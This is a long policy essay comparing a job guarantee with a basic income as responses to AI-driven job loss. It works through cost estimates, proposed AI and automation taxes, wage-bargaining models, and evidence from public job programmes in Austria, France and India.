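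Widerquist (2017), in *The Cost of Basic Income*, estimated that paying $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would have a gross cost of $3.4 trillion and a net cost of $539 billion, about 2.95% of national output. The net cost is the total gain of all households that would come out ahead. Widerquist, a philosopher and long-standing advocate of basic income, used census figures on household incomes and the same 50% tax as in the couple's example. The average gaining family, with about two members and $27,000 of income, would gain nearly $9,000.

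Repeating the calculation with 2024 incomes, and with payments of $16,000 and $8,000 to keep up with the poverty line, gives a net cost of about $784 billion, or 2.7% of national output. The gross cost is nearly $4.9 trillion. For 1967, the same method gives a net cost of over 9% of output. A payment tied to the poverty line gets cheaper relative to the economy as incomes grow, because the line rises only with prices.

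Widerquist is right that the gross figure exaggerates the burden, because nobody is worse off for receiving $12,000 and paying $12,000 in tax. But the net figure understates the burden on people. A single worker earning $20,000 would lose 50 cents of each extra dollar to the new tax, 10 cents to income tax and nearly 8 cents to payroll tax, and keep 32 cents. Some workers would work less as a result, which the calculation doesn't account for. The calculation also stops the new tax at the income where a household breaks even, and leaves open who would pay the remaining $539 billion. Widerquist uses it to isolate the cost of the payments, and doesn't recommend the tax as a practical plan.

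Most people would probably prefer a lower tax rate, but it would make the net cost much larger. Americans' personal income is about $27 trillion a year, so a flat 12% tax on all of it would cover $12,000 per adult. A couple earning $60,000 would pay $7,200 in tax and receive $24,000, a net gain of $16,800, whereas they would gain nothing under the 50% tax.

This may explain why *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (World Economic Forum, 2017), an advocate's essay, estimates a net cost of about $900 billion for a basic income of $12,000 per adult citizen and only $4,000 per child. It calculates net cost the same way Widerquist does. A voter learns more from the tax rates a plan requires than from either total.

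Some supporters would pay for a basic income partly by abolishing existing benefits. In 2015 the federal government spent $238 billion on food programmes, cash welfare, housing assistance and the earned income tax credit, according to Wray and colleagues. That money would cover 7% of Widerquist's gross cost, and many of the families losing those benefits would be poor. Hoynes and Rothstein found that, compared with existing programmes, a basic income would send a much larger share of its money to households without children or elderly or disabled members. They concluded that a basic income large enough to give poor families more than they get now would be enormously expensive.

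### How the costs change as more people lose work

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They cover three cases, in which 8.5 million, 17 million and 34 million people lack private jobs and want work. The smallest case is 5% of a labour force of 170 million. The figures assume that all of these people take a guaranteed job and that nobody leaves a private job for one. Each guaranteed job costs $75,000 gross, or $60,000 net after subtracting $12,000 in taxes and an average of $3,000 in saved benefits.

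The basic income is $12,000 for each of 270 million adults. Its net cost starts at a sixth of its gross cost, as in Widerquist's calculation. The net cost then rises by $12,000 for each additional person who loses a job, because people with no earnings pay none of the new tax.

| People without private jobs | 8.5 million | 17 million | 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the labour force | 5% | 10% | 20% |
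| Guaranteed jobs, gross | $0.64 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $2.55 trillion |
| Basic income, gross | $3.24 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $3.24 trillion |
| Guaranteed jobs, net | $0.51 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $2.04 trillion |
| Basic income, net | $0.54 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $0.85 trillion |

By gross cost, the job guarantee is cheaper than the basic income until it employs about 43 million people, a quarter of the labour force. By net cost, it is cheaper only until it employs about 9 million, though this figure is sensitive to the assumptions. It would rise to about 13 million if guaranteed jobs returned as much money as in the Levy simulation, leaving a net cost of $45,000 each, or to about 20 million if a gentler tax doubled the starting net cost of the basic income.

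The estimate of $75,000 per job may be low because it uses the Levy proportions, which leave only about $6,400 per worker for health insurance and childcare after the employer's payroll tax. With the benefits and supplies that Paul and colleagues budgeted, adjusted for inflation, a job would cost about $84,000.

With 17 million people out of work, the guarantee would pay them $884 billion in wages, while the basic income would pay them $204 billion. Paying every adult as much as a guaranteed job does would cost $14 trillion a year, over two-fifths of national output. The basic income in the table has a low net cost largely because it pays less than a quarter of a guaranteed wage. Unlike the basic income, the guarantee also pays for public services, though the value of the work those 17 million people would do is uncertain.

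### Does the government need to raise taxes first?

Paul and colleagues suggested paying for guaranteed jobs with savings on existing programmes and a tax on financial trades, large estates or carbon. Wray and colleagues said that their programme needed no tax increase, in keeping with the modern monetary theory (MMT) view that the real limit on government spending is the supply of people and materials.

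On that view, the $75,000 is the wrong measure of cost. If an unemployed person spends the year maintaining a park, the rest of the country gives up some tools, some of a supervisor's time and the goods the worker now buys. If a cook leaves a restaurant to do the same work, the country also gives up the meals the cook would have made. Take-up therefore matters as much to MMT's case as to a conventional budget, because workers who leave other jobs were already producing something.

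Even on MMT's reasoning, either programme would need some new taxes today. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 and prices have been rising faster than pay, so the economy has little slack to absorb several hundred billion dollars of extra spending. The taxes would not have to cover all of that spending. Conventional budgeting would require more tax, but the two approaches differ less in practice than in principle when the economy is near capacity.

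Faster growth from AI might supply some of the money. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate how several scenarios would affect the federal debt. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that the debt will rise from 101% of national output in 2026 to 175% in thirty years, then add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth in private business.

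If everyone's income rises in proportion, output is about 16% higher after thirty years and the debt is lower by 39% of output. If all the gains go to the richest fifth of households, the debt is lower by 49% of output, because those households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. Dynan and colleagues expect roughly the same reduction if AI also keeps about 3 million more people out of work at any time.

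A job guarantee with a net cost of 1.5% of output, close to the top of the Levy range, would add about 45% of output to the debt over thirty years if interest rates matched the growth rate. That would use up most or all of the gain. A basic income with a net cost of 2.7% would add about 80%.

Much of the gain is also doubtful. In the first case, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, retirees' pensions rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually let most kinds of spending grow with national output, so the improvement may never appear.

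### When wages are a smaller share of income

The federal government depends heavily on paid work for its revenue. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of it, and much of the income tax comes from wages. If a firm replaces an accountant earning $60,000 with $30,000 of AI services, the government loses about $14,200 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. The firm saves about $35,000, including its share of the payroll tax, and pays the 21% corporate tax on that, or about $7,300. The AI company may owe little or no tax on its $30,000 for some time, because it can deduct the cost of new data-centre equipment immediately. In that case, the federal revenue from the accountant's job falls by about half just as the accountant needs help.

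The loss could be smaller, because some shareholders pay tax on their dividends, the accountant may find other work, and the AI company will owe more once it stops expanding. Dynan and colleagues also estimate that automation can raise revenue when the gains go to highly paid people, who face higher income tax rates. But the Social Security payroll tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's pay in 2026, so Social Security loses money when earnings shift to people paid more than that.

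In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme case, productivity grows one percentage point faster each year, 6% of workers are permanently displaced, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Guaranteed jobs for those 10 million people would cost about $765 billion, or 2.4% of today's output. After ten years of such growth, the extra output could be several times that cost. The country could easily afford the jobs, but only if the government had found a way to tax income from capital.

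### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Greg Casar, whose op-ed called for taxing AI to create jobs, has since put the idea into a bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). He introduced it in the House on 6 August 2026 with two fellow Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It went to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means.

Large AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell (the small pieces of text used to measure and bill AI use) or a tax on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the rates start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. Charging the higher of the two protects the government's revenue if tokens become very cheap. Anyone can download and run an open-weight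 model without buying tokens, so for these models the tax falls on companies that use them to reduce workforce costs.

The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. It would make grants to states, cities, tribes, non-profits, unions and educational institutions to create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Representative Casar, 2026). A summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, describes the grants as competitive and the jobs as full-time, with at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

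The bill does not create a job guarantee, because applicants for grants would compete for a limited sum and an unemployed person would have no right to be hired. Its opening rates would also fund very few jobs. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue raises $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs at $75,000 each. At that rate, a million jobs would require $2.5 trillion of taxable revenue. Funding the 8.5 million jobs in the table from $1 trillion of revenue would take a 64% rate.

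The automatic increase is the bill's most useful feature, since Congress would not have to vote for more money during a crisis. But the tax rate would rise with unemployment from any cause. In an ordinary recession, a collapse in house building could raise the prices a hospital pays for AI services. The extra spending on jobs would still support the economy, though by less than if the government borrowed the money and raised the tax later.

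Casar argued in The American Prospect that the tax would both slow the loss of jobs and pay for new ones, but these goals conflict. A tax high enough to discourage companies from replacing people would shrink the sales it depends on, while one low enough not to reduce sales would raise steadier revenue but save few jobs. Casar also argued that the tax would be practical because AI companies already track tokens to bill their largest customers. But the rule for open-weight models would be hard to enforce whatever the tax rate, because tax officials would have to establish why a company employed fewer people.

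### Other ways to tax automation

Several rival plans would tax AI in other ways. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants to change the tax treatment of data centres and add an excise tax, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centres' energy use. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, arguing that the current tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and that the government will need other revenue if fewer people pay income tax.

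Senator Bernie Sanders proposes public ownership. In his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), he argues that the public should share in AI's wealth because its economic value comes from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. Osmonbekov describes a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies.

A public fund that owned shares would protect the public's income if profits grew at the expense of wages, but it would have to be very large to support a basic income. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each adult about $150. Paying each adult $12,000 would take a fund of $81 trillion, roughly two and a half times the country's annual output. The $1 trillion fund's yearly payout could instead pay for about 530,000 guaranteed jobs.

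A consumption tax would be a more reliable source of revenue than a token tax or a payroll tax, because it collects the same amount on a meal whether a person or a machine cooked it. Americans spend about $22 trillion a year on consumption, so a tax of about 15% on all of it would cover $12,000 per adult. The rate would have to be higher if Congress exempted rent and health care. The tax would take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn, but the payment would more than make up for it. A couple who spend $60,000 a year would pay about $9,000 in tax and receive $24,000.

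## Wages, employers' power and the incentive to automate

Both policies could change what private employers have to offer, because pay depends partly on what a worker can fall back on. Suppose a packer's work earns a warehouse $1,000 a week after costs other than wages, and without the job the packer would draw $300 a week in unemployment benefits. Any wage between $300 and $1,000 leaves both sides better off than if the packer left. If they have equal bargaining power, they would agree on $650, halfway between the two.

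### A job or cash to fall back on

A guaranteed job at $600 a week raises the bottom of that range and moves the middle to $800, so the packer gains $150 a week without taking the guaranteed job. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner point out in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that such an offer sets a minimum for conditions as well as pay. If the guaranteed job came with health insurance worth $150 a week to the packer, the warehouse would have to pay about $875 or provide insurance itself.

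The packer receives a basic income of $1,000 a month, or about $230 a week, with or without the job. Taking the job still means giving up $300 in benefits, so in this simple bargain the wage stays at $650. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result for a standard model in which an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

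A basic income has some effect on wages because an extra dollar usually matters more to poorer people. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the packer's wage is about $594 without the payment and $611 with it. The gain is larger for people with less to fall back on, such as Americans who quit their jobs, who usually can't claim unemployment benefits. A packer who could count on only $100 a week from relatives would earn about $413 without the payment and $471 with it.

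A very large payment could have the opposite effect. Bernhard and colleagues let jobs differ in how pleasant they are, and in one version of their model, unemployed people with plenty of cash benefit little from more of it. They want what only a job provides, so they accept offers more readily and employers keep more of the gain from hiring them.

The limited evidence favours jobs over cash as a source of bargaining power. *Basic Income and the Labour Market* (Green, 2023) cites research by the economist Paul Beaudry and colleagues, who found that wages respond strongly when better-paying industries offer workers an alternative. A study in Austria found that changing unemployment benefits had no effect on wages. Green, who sat on a panel that advised British Columbia against a basic income, suspects that employers don't believe anyone would quit to live at the poverty line. A guaranteed job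 would be a more believable alternative, though neither study looked at one.

Green also doubts that a basic income would improve working conditions. If cooling a hot warehouse costs $30 a week per worker, and packers dislike the heat as much as losing $50 a week, the warehouse does better to cool the building than to pay them extra to put up with the heat. If cooling costs $70, it does better to pay. A basic income changes neither the cost of cooling nor the $50. Green admits that this model treats workers as freer to leave than they are, and recommends regulation and collective action by staff. A guaranteed job with regular hours would at least give packers a better job to leave for, but it can't help people who are too ill to work or are caring for someone full time, whereas a basic income would reach them.

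### Would a basic income subsidise low pay?

Many supporters of the job guarantee say that a basic income would let employers pay less. Their usual example is England's Speenhamland system. In May 1795, after poor harvests had made bread very expensive, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire decided that poor families should have a minimum income based on the price of bread and family size. If wages fell short, the parish would pay the difference. Yves Smith, in *Job Guarantee Versus Basic Income Guarantee* (2016), a post on the blog Naked Capitalism, tells supporters of basic income to consider how this system lowered wages and subsidised employers.

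The story that parish relief let farmers cut wages became famous through Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), though Marx and Engels had told a version of it earlier. Suppose a farmer pays eight shillings a week and the parish adds four. If the farmer cuts the wage to seven, the parish adds five, and the labourer still has twelve. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) describes how Martin Anderson, an aide in the Nixon White House, used Polanyi's account to argue against a guaranteed income for families. Nixon took the argument seriously enough to ask for a check of the history.

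Historians have since rejected most of the story. Block and Somers, two sociologists who reviewed four decades of research, conclude that few parishes used the bread scale, and that these used it mainly in years of famine prices or, after 1813, to support farm workers who had no work in winter. One study of sixteen Berkshire parishes found none that used it throughout the period. Farmers also had to compete for good workers, who could often walk to a job in the next parish. Farm wages nearly doubled between 1790 and 1812, fell by almost a third in the depression after the Napoleonic Wars, and were rising again by the time Parliament cut relief in 1834.

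Block and Somers blame rural poverty on unemployment, the loss of common land and the decline of village crafts. Clark and Page (2019), in *Welfare reform, 1834*, compared parishes with very different relief rules and found no evidence of the harm that economists of the time had blamed on relief.

The roundsman system of the period subsidised employers directly. Some parishes sent unemployed labourers to farmers who paid below the market rate, and made up the rest of their income. Coppola Comment's *An Experiment with Basic Income* (2019) calls this "in effect a job guarantee". The comparison is loose, because the labourers worked for private farmers and had to accept the work. But a government that lent guaranteed workers to private firms at below-market rates would create the same subsidy.

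The English system also differed from a basic income in how it responded to wage cuts. *Speenhamland, automation and the basic income* (Pitts, 2017) revived the warning and applied it to automation. The basic income advocate Malcolm Torry replied in *Speenhamland, automation, and Basic Income* that the parishes guaranteed a net income, which a basic income does not. A labourer whose wage fell from eight shillings to seven therefore lost nothing. Under a basic income, the labourer would lose the full shilling, so workers would have good reason to resist the cut.

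Kasy and Lehner make the same case using modern theory. In standard models, a basic income could lower wages only if it made people's alternatives to a job worse or made them want to work more, and they expect neither. Benefits available only to people in work, such as the American earned income tax credit, are more likely to hold wages down, because someone who quits loses the benefit as well as the wage. They allow one exception, that recipients might care less about small differences in pay, so an employer could underpay them without losing staff. They found no sign of this in the German trial that Kasy helped to run, but its 107 recipients were too few to change how employers set pay.

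Green's objection is stronger because it concerns a basic income that replaces existing welfare. Suppose a shop assistant's work is worth $700 a week to the shop, welfare pays $300 a week to people without jobs, and the wage is set halfway between the two, at $500. Now the government abolishes that welfare and pays everyone up to $385 a week (about $20,000 a year), less 50 cents for each dollar earned. The assistant now gains from any wage above zero, so the halfway point falls to $350. The assistant's total income rises from $500 to $560 a week, but the shop pays $150 less in wages.

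Better-paid workers would also gain from this change. Someone whose work is worth $1,500 a week earns too much to receive any of the payment while employed, but would have $385 a week to fall back on after losing the job, instead of $300. This would raise the wage from $900 to about $940.

These results come from a model, and a minimum wage above $8.75 an hour would prevent some of the fall in the shop assistant's pay. They also explain why Green seems to disagree with Kasy and Lehner. A basic income added to existing benefits has no obvious way of lowering wages, while one that replaces them can lower the lowest wages. The United States has less to replace than Canada, because it gives childless adults very little cash once their unemployment benefits run out.

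The best evidence on how employers respond comes from the Canadian town of Dauphin, where every resident was eligible for a guaranteed income in the late 1970s. According to the Basic Income Earth Network, David Calnitsky analysed an old survey of local firms and found support for the view that the payments raised wages. He also warns that a payment that replaced other welfare could leave people easier to exploit. One town's temporary scheme can't show what a permanent national one would do, but the Dauphin evidence counts against the claim that a basic income subsidises low wages.

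### Firms that could not match the guarantee

A job guarantee has the opposite problem, since some private employers could not afford to match its wage. A job worth $550 a week to an employer can exist today at a wage of $425. Once the worker can earn $600 in a guaranteed job, no wage is acceptable to both sides, and the private job disappears.

Tcherneva calls this pressure on private firms "a feature, not a bug". Her example is an Uber driver who could instead run a meals service or drive community transport, with regular hours, full benefits and a living wage. Ride-hailing and delivery companies would then have to offer drivers more. Her argument is good where employers underpay because workers have no alternative. The shop in the previous example could raise the assistant's pay from $500 to $650 and still gain $50 a week from the job.

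This answer is weaker for small businesses with little profit to give up. A café might survive because it and its local rivals would face the same wage floor and could all raise their prices, and because workers in guaranteed jobs would have more to spend than people on benefits. A small clothing workshop that competes with imports could not raise its prices. Some shopkeepers who earn less than $600 a week might close their own businesses and take guaranteed jobs.

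The closures would be worthwhile if the public work were more valuable than the private work it replaced. That is likely when someone moves from telemarketing to caring for old people, but less likely once the programme has run out of useful projects.

Private firms could also lose customers. Kasy and Lehner note that a guarantee would reduce private hiring if its workers provided goods or services people already buy. Free public childcare, for instance, would take business from private nurseries. In their study of a job guarantee in the Austrian town of Marienthal, they found no sign that public jobs displaced private ones. But the programme admitted only people who had been out of work for at least nine months, so it could hardly draw staff away from local firms.

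A basic income would also reduce the labour available to employers, though the loss would be spread more widely. Green expects that a guarantee of $20,000 a year, reduced by half of earnings, would cut total hours worked in British Columbia by 0.6% to 1.7%. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found a larger effect among low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month. The share of them working or looking for work fell by 3.9 percentage points.

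### The incentive to automate

A machine gives the employer a fallback too. If one could do the packer's job for $700 a week, the warehouse would pay no more than that, and the bargained wage would fall from $650 to $500. If the packer could take a guaranteed job at $600 a week, the wage would fall from $800 to $650. The packer would keep the warehouse job in both cases.

Suppose the machine's cost then falls to $500 a week. Without a guarantee, the packer would accept $400 and stay, but with one the packer would refuse anything below $600 and the warehouse would buy the machine. The guarantee doubles the price at which a machine replaces the packer, from $300 to $600. The packer would move straight into public work, but the country would gain only if that work were worth more than the machine's $500 a week.

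A basic income paid on top of unemployment benefits would leave the threshold near $300. The threshold might rise a little if recipients valued their free time more, and any cut in working hours would also push employers towards machines. If the payment replaced unemployment benefits, the packer would accept less than $300, which would make labour cheaper and delay automation.

All of this is inference, since no country has run either policy on a scale that would show its effect on automation. Firms seem to choose technology to suit the workers available, which is indirect support. Green notes that when more people get degrees, the pay advantage of graduates often holds steady or grows, which suggests that firms adopt technology that uses graduates. Green therefore thinks that if a basic income raised wages, it would push firms towards technology that replaces people.

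Apart from the wage, firms might automate too much because a firm that lays off workers bears only part of the resulting loss in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competing firms whose workers are also their customers. Suppose AI costing $300 a week can replace a worker who costs $1,000, saving the firm $700. The worker falls back on $300 in benefits and has $700 less to spend, half of which would have gone to firms in this industry. The industry loses $350 in sales, but if it has seven equal firms, the one that made the layoff loses only $50. Each firm therefore keeps replacing people until the extra cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches $650 a week. All seven would make more profit if they stopped when that cost reached $350.

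A basic income doesn't change this calculation, because it adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm lays anyone off. By the same arithmetic, a guaranteed job would help, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not examine one. A laid-off worker earning $600 in public work cuts spending in the industry by $200 instead of $350. If ordinary wages stay the same, firms replace slightly more people, stopping at about $671, but the most profitable stopping point for firms as a group rises from $350 to $500, so less of the automation is excessive.

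Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task. In this example, the tax would have to be $300 a week per replaced worker, or about $170 with the guarantee in place. The opening rate in Greg Casar's bill, 3% of AI revenue, would add $9 to the $300 AI service. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model covers a single industry and has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls, so the problem is probably smaller in a whole economy than in the model.

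A wage floor or a modest tax would have little effect on whether firms automate most office jobs that AI can already do. A firm that can replace a $60,000 accountant with $30,000 of AI services will do so whether the guaranteed wage is $15 or $20 an hour. A floor is more likely to lead employers to automate in kitchens, warehouses and shops, where pay is low and a robot still costs about as much as a person.

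## What public job programmes have achieved

Supporters of a job guarantee expect it to end long-term unemployment, raise private-sector wages and displace few ordinary jobs. Governments have tried parts of the idea in Austria, France, India and Argentina, and researchers have measured several of the effects.

### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, a pilot run by the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna. The town includes Marienthal, the factory settlement where the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. Kasy and Lehner helped design the pilot and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), which the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* accepted in February 2026.

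Residents could join once they had been out of work for a year, or for nine months if they were unemployed when the pilot began. Sixty-two people qualified at the start and another 50 later. The first 62 had spent nearly half of the previous ten years unemployed. Just under a third had a recorded disability or medical condition, and more than half had no education beyond compulsory schooling.

Participants began with up to eight weeks of training and counselling. They could lose their unemployment benefits if they refused this stage, but they could turn down the job without penalty. When a private firm hired a participant, the employment service paid the full labour cost for three months and 66% for another nine. A new non-profit company employed the participants no firm hired. They renovated furniture, kept bees, looked after public gardens, helped old people with daily tasks and refurbished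 the local museum. Managers adapted the tasks to each person's health and offered part-time hours. Pay followed the minimum in Austria's collective agreements, about 1,500 euros a month in 2020, which was less than half the local average of 3,308 euros.

Everyone who received a job offer after the training accepted it, which is strong evidence that long-term unemployed people want to work. Of the 112 people eligible, 80 found work: 45 in the non-profit company, 22 in subsidised private jobs and 13 in ordinary ones. A few people never received an offer because they were ill, were in prison or had already found a job, according to an early version of the study (Kasy and Lehner, 2023).

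### Effects on the participants

Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 people into 31 pairs, matching them on sex, age, schooling, health, family migration history, benefit level and time spent unemployed. They picked one person from each pair at random to start first. The early group began training in October 2020 and was due to start work in December, while the late group followed in February and April 2021. A survey in February 2021 therefore compared people who had started their jobs with similar people who were about to start theirs.

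The early group had worked on 53% of the days since October, compared with 6% for the late group. Its average monthly income was 1,280 euros, compared with 888. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average well-being was 0.73, compared with 0.58. It also scored higher on an index of what people get from work, including money, contact with others and a structured day. Anxiety, depression and physical health showed no clear change.

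Only 21 people in the early group and 22 in the late group completed most of the survey, so comparing the two groups could detect only large effects. The late group also knew that jobs were coming. Its members already reported higher social status and a greater recent improvement in well-being than similar unemployed people in other towns. This suggests that the promise of a job helped before the work began, but the comparison with other towns is weaker because only about a third of those people answered the survey. Participants still had most of their gains a year later.

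### Effects on the town

Kasy and Lehner compared the whole town with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places chosen to match the town's past record. Seven towns made up almost all of the average, and Ebreichsdorf alone accounted for nearly half. Kasy and Lehner registered the weights before the pilot began, so they could not pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

By April 2021 the pilot had cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population. Kasy and Lehner ran the same analysis on 25 similar towns as if each had had a job guarantee, and none showed as large a fall. The effect on the town itself was probably larger, because the figures cover a whole postcode area. Only about half of the area's long-term unemployed residents lived in the town and could join, according to the February 2025 version of Kasy and Lehner's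 paper.

The effect on total unemployment is less certain. The unemployment rate fell by about one point relative to the synthetic control, but roughly three in ten comparison towns did better on the same measure, so chance could explain the result.

Short-term unemployment did not rise systematically, and Kasy and Lehner conclude that the guaranteed jobs did not displace private ones. Their test could rule out only large displacement. If each of the roughly 60 guaranteed jobs had displaced a private job, short-term unemployment would have risen from 3% to 4.5%, which they would have detected. They might have missed a rise of less than one percentage point, or about 40 people. The figures also count people where they live, so they would not include a gardener from another town who lost a contract to the non-profit company.

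Kasy and Lehner found that people in Gramatneusiedl got jobs at a higher rate than people in the comparison towns in each of the first nine months of unemployment. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the numbers are small. A guarantee that starts after nine or twelve months might tempt people to stop looking for work and wait, but the pilot gives no sign that they did.

Over the three and a half years, the people eligible at the start spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 days for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs account for 518 of the 555 extra days. Participants spent 198 days in ordinary employment, compared with 169 for the similar group, and 17 days in self-employment, compared with 8. The pilot gave work to people whom employers had passed over for years, but did much less to move them into ordinary jobs. Its founders had not expected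 most participants to move into such jobs.

### What the pilot cost

The pilot had a budget of 7.4 million euros, which Lehner (2023) calculated as 29,841 euros per participant per year. EUobserver's *Austria's 'Job Guarantee'* compared this with a figure of about 30,000 euros for the cost of an unemployed person to the state, and said the guarantee had the "same price". The later evaluation does not support that claim. Similar people in the comparison towns cost about 850 euros a month in benefits and employment services, or 10,200 euros a year, while the people eligible in Gramatneusiedl cost 1,092 euros a month.

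In the accepted version, spending on programmes was 847 euros higher per person per month than in the comparison towns. Benefit payments were 489 euros lower, the non-profit company earned 116 euros by selling its work, and the state collected 5 euros more in taxes and contributions. The net cost was therefore 237 euros. Participants' gross wages were 597 euros higher, but after tax and lost benefits their net income was only 102 euros higher.

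Earlier versions of the study gave very different figures, and some are still in circulation.

| Version | Months covered by the cost | Monthly cost per person | Monthly income gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2020 to December 2022 | €388 | €390 |
| June 2025 | October 2020 to March 2024 | €242 | €390, to December 2022 only |
| Accepted version, February 2026 | October 2020 to March 2024 | €237 | €102 |

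In the 2025 versions of Kasy and Lehner's paper, the income gain matched the cost, so the guarantee appeared to pay for itself. But the February version stopped at the end of 2022 and missed the cheaper final months. Its income gain is almost the same as the gap between the early and late groups in February 2021, when few of the people without guaranteed jobs had found other work. The June version extended the costs to the end of the pilot but kept the old income figure. The accepted version uses official earnings records for the whole period and subtracts tax and lost benefits from the gain.

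*How job guarantee programmes can eliminate long-term unemployment*, from the Oxford Department of Economics, also gives the older cost figures. Kasy and Lehner's policy brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, from the month the journal accepted the study, gives another pair of figures, a cost of about 220 euros and a gain of 153 euros. The figures in the accepted study are the ones to use.

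If a euro of income for a participant is worth as much as a euro in the state budget, the remaining cost is 135 euros a month, which paid for the participants' better lives and the work they did. That seems good value for people whom other programmes had failed for years. The net cost fell from 443 euros a month in the first half of the pilot to 41 euros in the second, and the income gain rose to 228 euros. Kasy and Lehner attribute the change to participants moving into ordinary jobs.

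A job guarantee would have a higher net cost in a country with a thinner safety net. Austria pays means-tested benefits to long-term unemployed people indefinitely, so each guaranteed job saved the government a substantial amount in benefits. If there had been no benefits to save and a quarter of the extra wages had come back in tax, each job would have cost about 580 euros a month, more than twice as much. Participants would also have gained far more, because they would have started with no benefits. Most long-term unemployed Americans are closer to that situation than to the Austrian one.

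### Austrian workers over 50

The evaluation of Marienthal ends with the pilot, so it can't show whether participants kept working without the guarantee. An earlier Austrian scheme, Aktion 20.000, gives some evidence on that. In 2017 the government began paying, for up to two years, the full wages of long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over in jobs with local authorities and non-profit organisations. The scheme was named after the number of jobs planned, but in early 2018 a new government stopped taking people on, and only a fraction of that number took part.

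The age limit made the scheme easy to evaluate, and *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate the scheme's effect. People aged 50 and one month could join and people aged 49 and eleven months could not, but the two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden jump in employment at the age limit must come from the scheme. If, for example, being old enough raised the share of people who took part by 10 percentage points and the share who later held ordinary jobs by 4 points, then taking part raised the chance of an ordinary job by 40 points for those who joined because they were old enough.

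The actual estimate was 43 points, two years after the scheme ended. This is more informative than a figure from during the scheme, when the state was paying for the jobs. Most of the gain came from people who moved to new firms and industries, not from subsidised employers keeping their staff. Ahammer and colleagues found no sign that other workers lost out, and no effect on health in the short run.

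This is a much better result than most public employment programmes have achieved. In reviews of hundreds of evaluations, the economist David Card and colleagues found that such programmes generally do little for participants' later chances of ordinary work. Two years in a job may have given participants here a record that employers trusted. But the estimate applies to people close to 50, who still have many working years ahead, and it may be too optimistic for someone of 60. The result also depends on private firms wanting to hire.

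### France's zero-unemployment territories

Under a French scheme that began in 2016, a village or urban district can become a "zero long-term unemployment territory" and set up an enterprise to provide permanent jobs. Residents who want a job can join if they have been out of work for more than a year and have lived there for at least six months. They earn the national minimum wage and choose their own hours. Parliament allowed ten territories in 2016 and at least 50 more in December 2020.

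The anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World, which developed the idea, argued that long-term unemployment already cost the state about as much as a job would, through benefits, social services and lost taxes. In 2019 government inspectors concluded that the savings were much smaller than the campaigners believed. The Marienthal figures are consistent with this, since even in Austria the saved benefits covered only 58% of the extra spending. An independent scientific committee reported in 2021 that the first territories had improved recruits' working lives and well-being. The national audit court acknowledged such improvements in June 2025 but judged the scheme expensive and wanted it to concentrate on the people furthest from work.

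The 2020 law extended the experiment for five years from July 2021, so the territories needed new legislation to continue beyond June 2026. The right to a job has never applied outside these territories.

Permanent contracts suit the French aim of ending long-term unemployment in a particular area. But because people have little reason to leave a permanent job, such contracts don't suit MMT's aim of maintaining a pool of workers whom private employers hire away in good times.

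### India's rural guarantee and private wages

The largest programme of this kind is in India, where the National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 gave every rural household the right to 100 days a year of unskilled manual work at a set wage. If officials failed to provide work within 15 days, they owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. In recent years the scheme has employed more than 50 million households a year, for about 50 days each.

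The best evidence on how a guarantee affects private employers comes from the state of Andhra Pradesh. Officials there introduced smartcards to check workers' fingerprints before paying them. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar arranged for 157 sub-districts, with about 20 million people, to receive the cards in a random order. Workers in the early sub-districts got their pay sooner, and officials stole less of it. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023) reports that the earnings of households in the scheme rose by 14% and that poverty fell by 26%. Only about a seventh of the extra income came from the scheme itself. The rest came from other earnings, because private wages and employment both rose.

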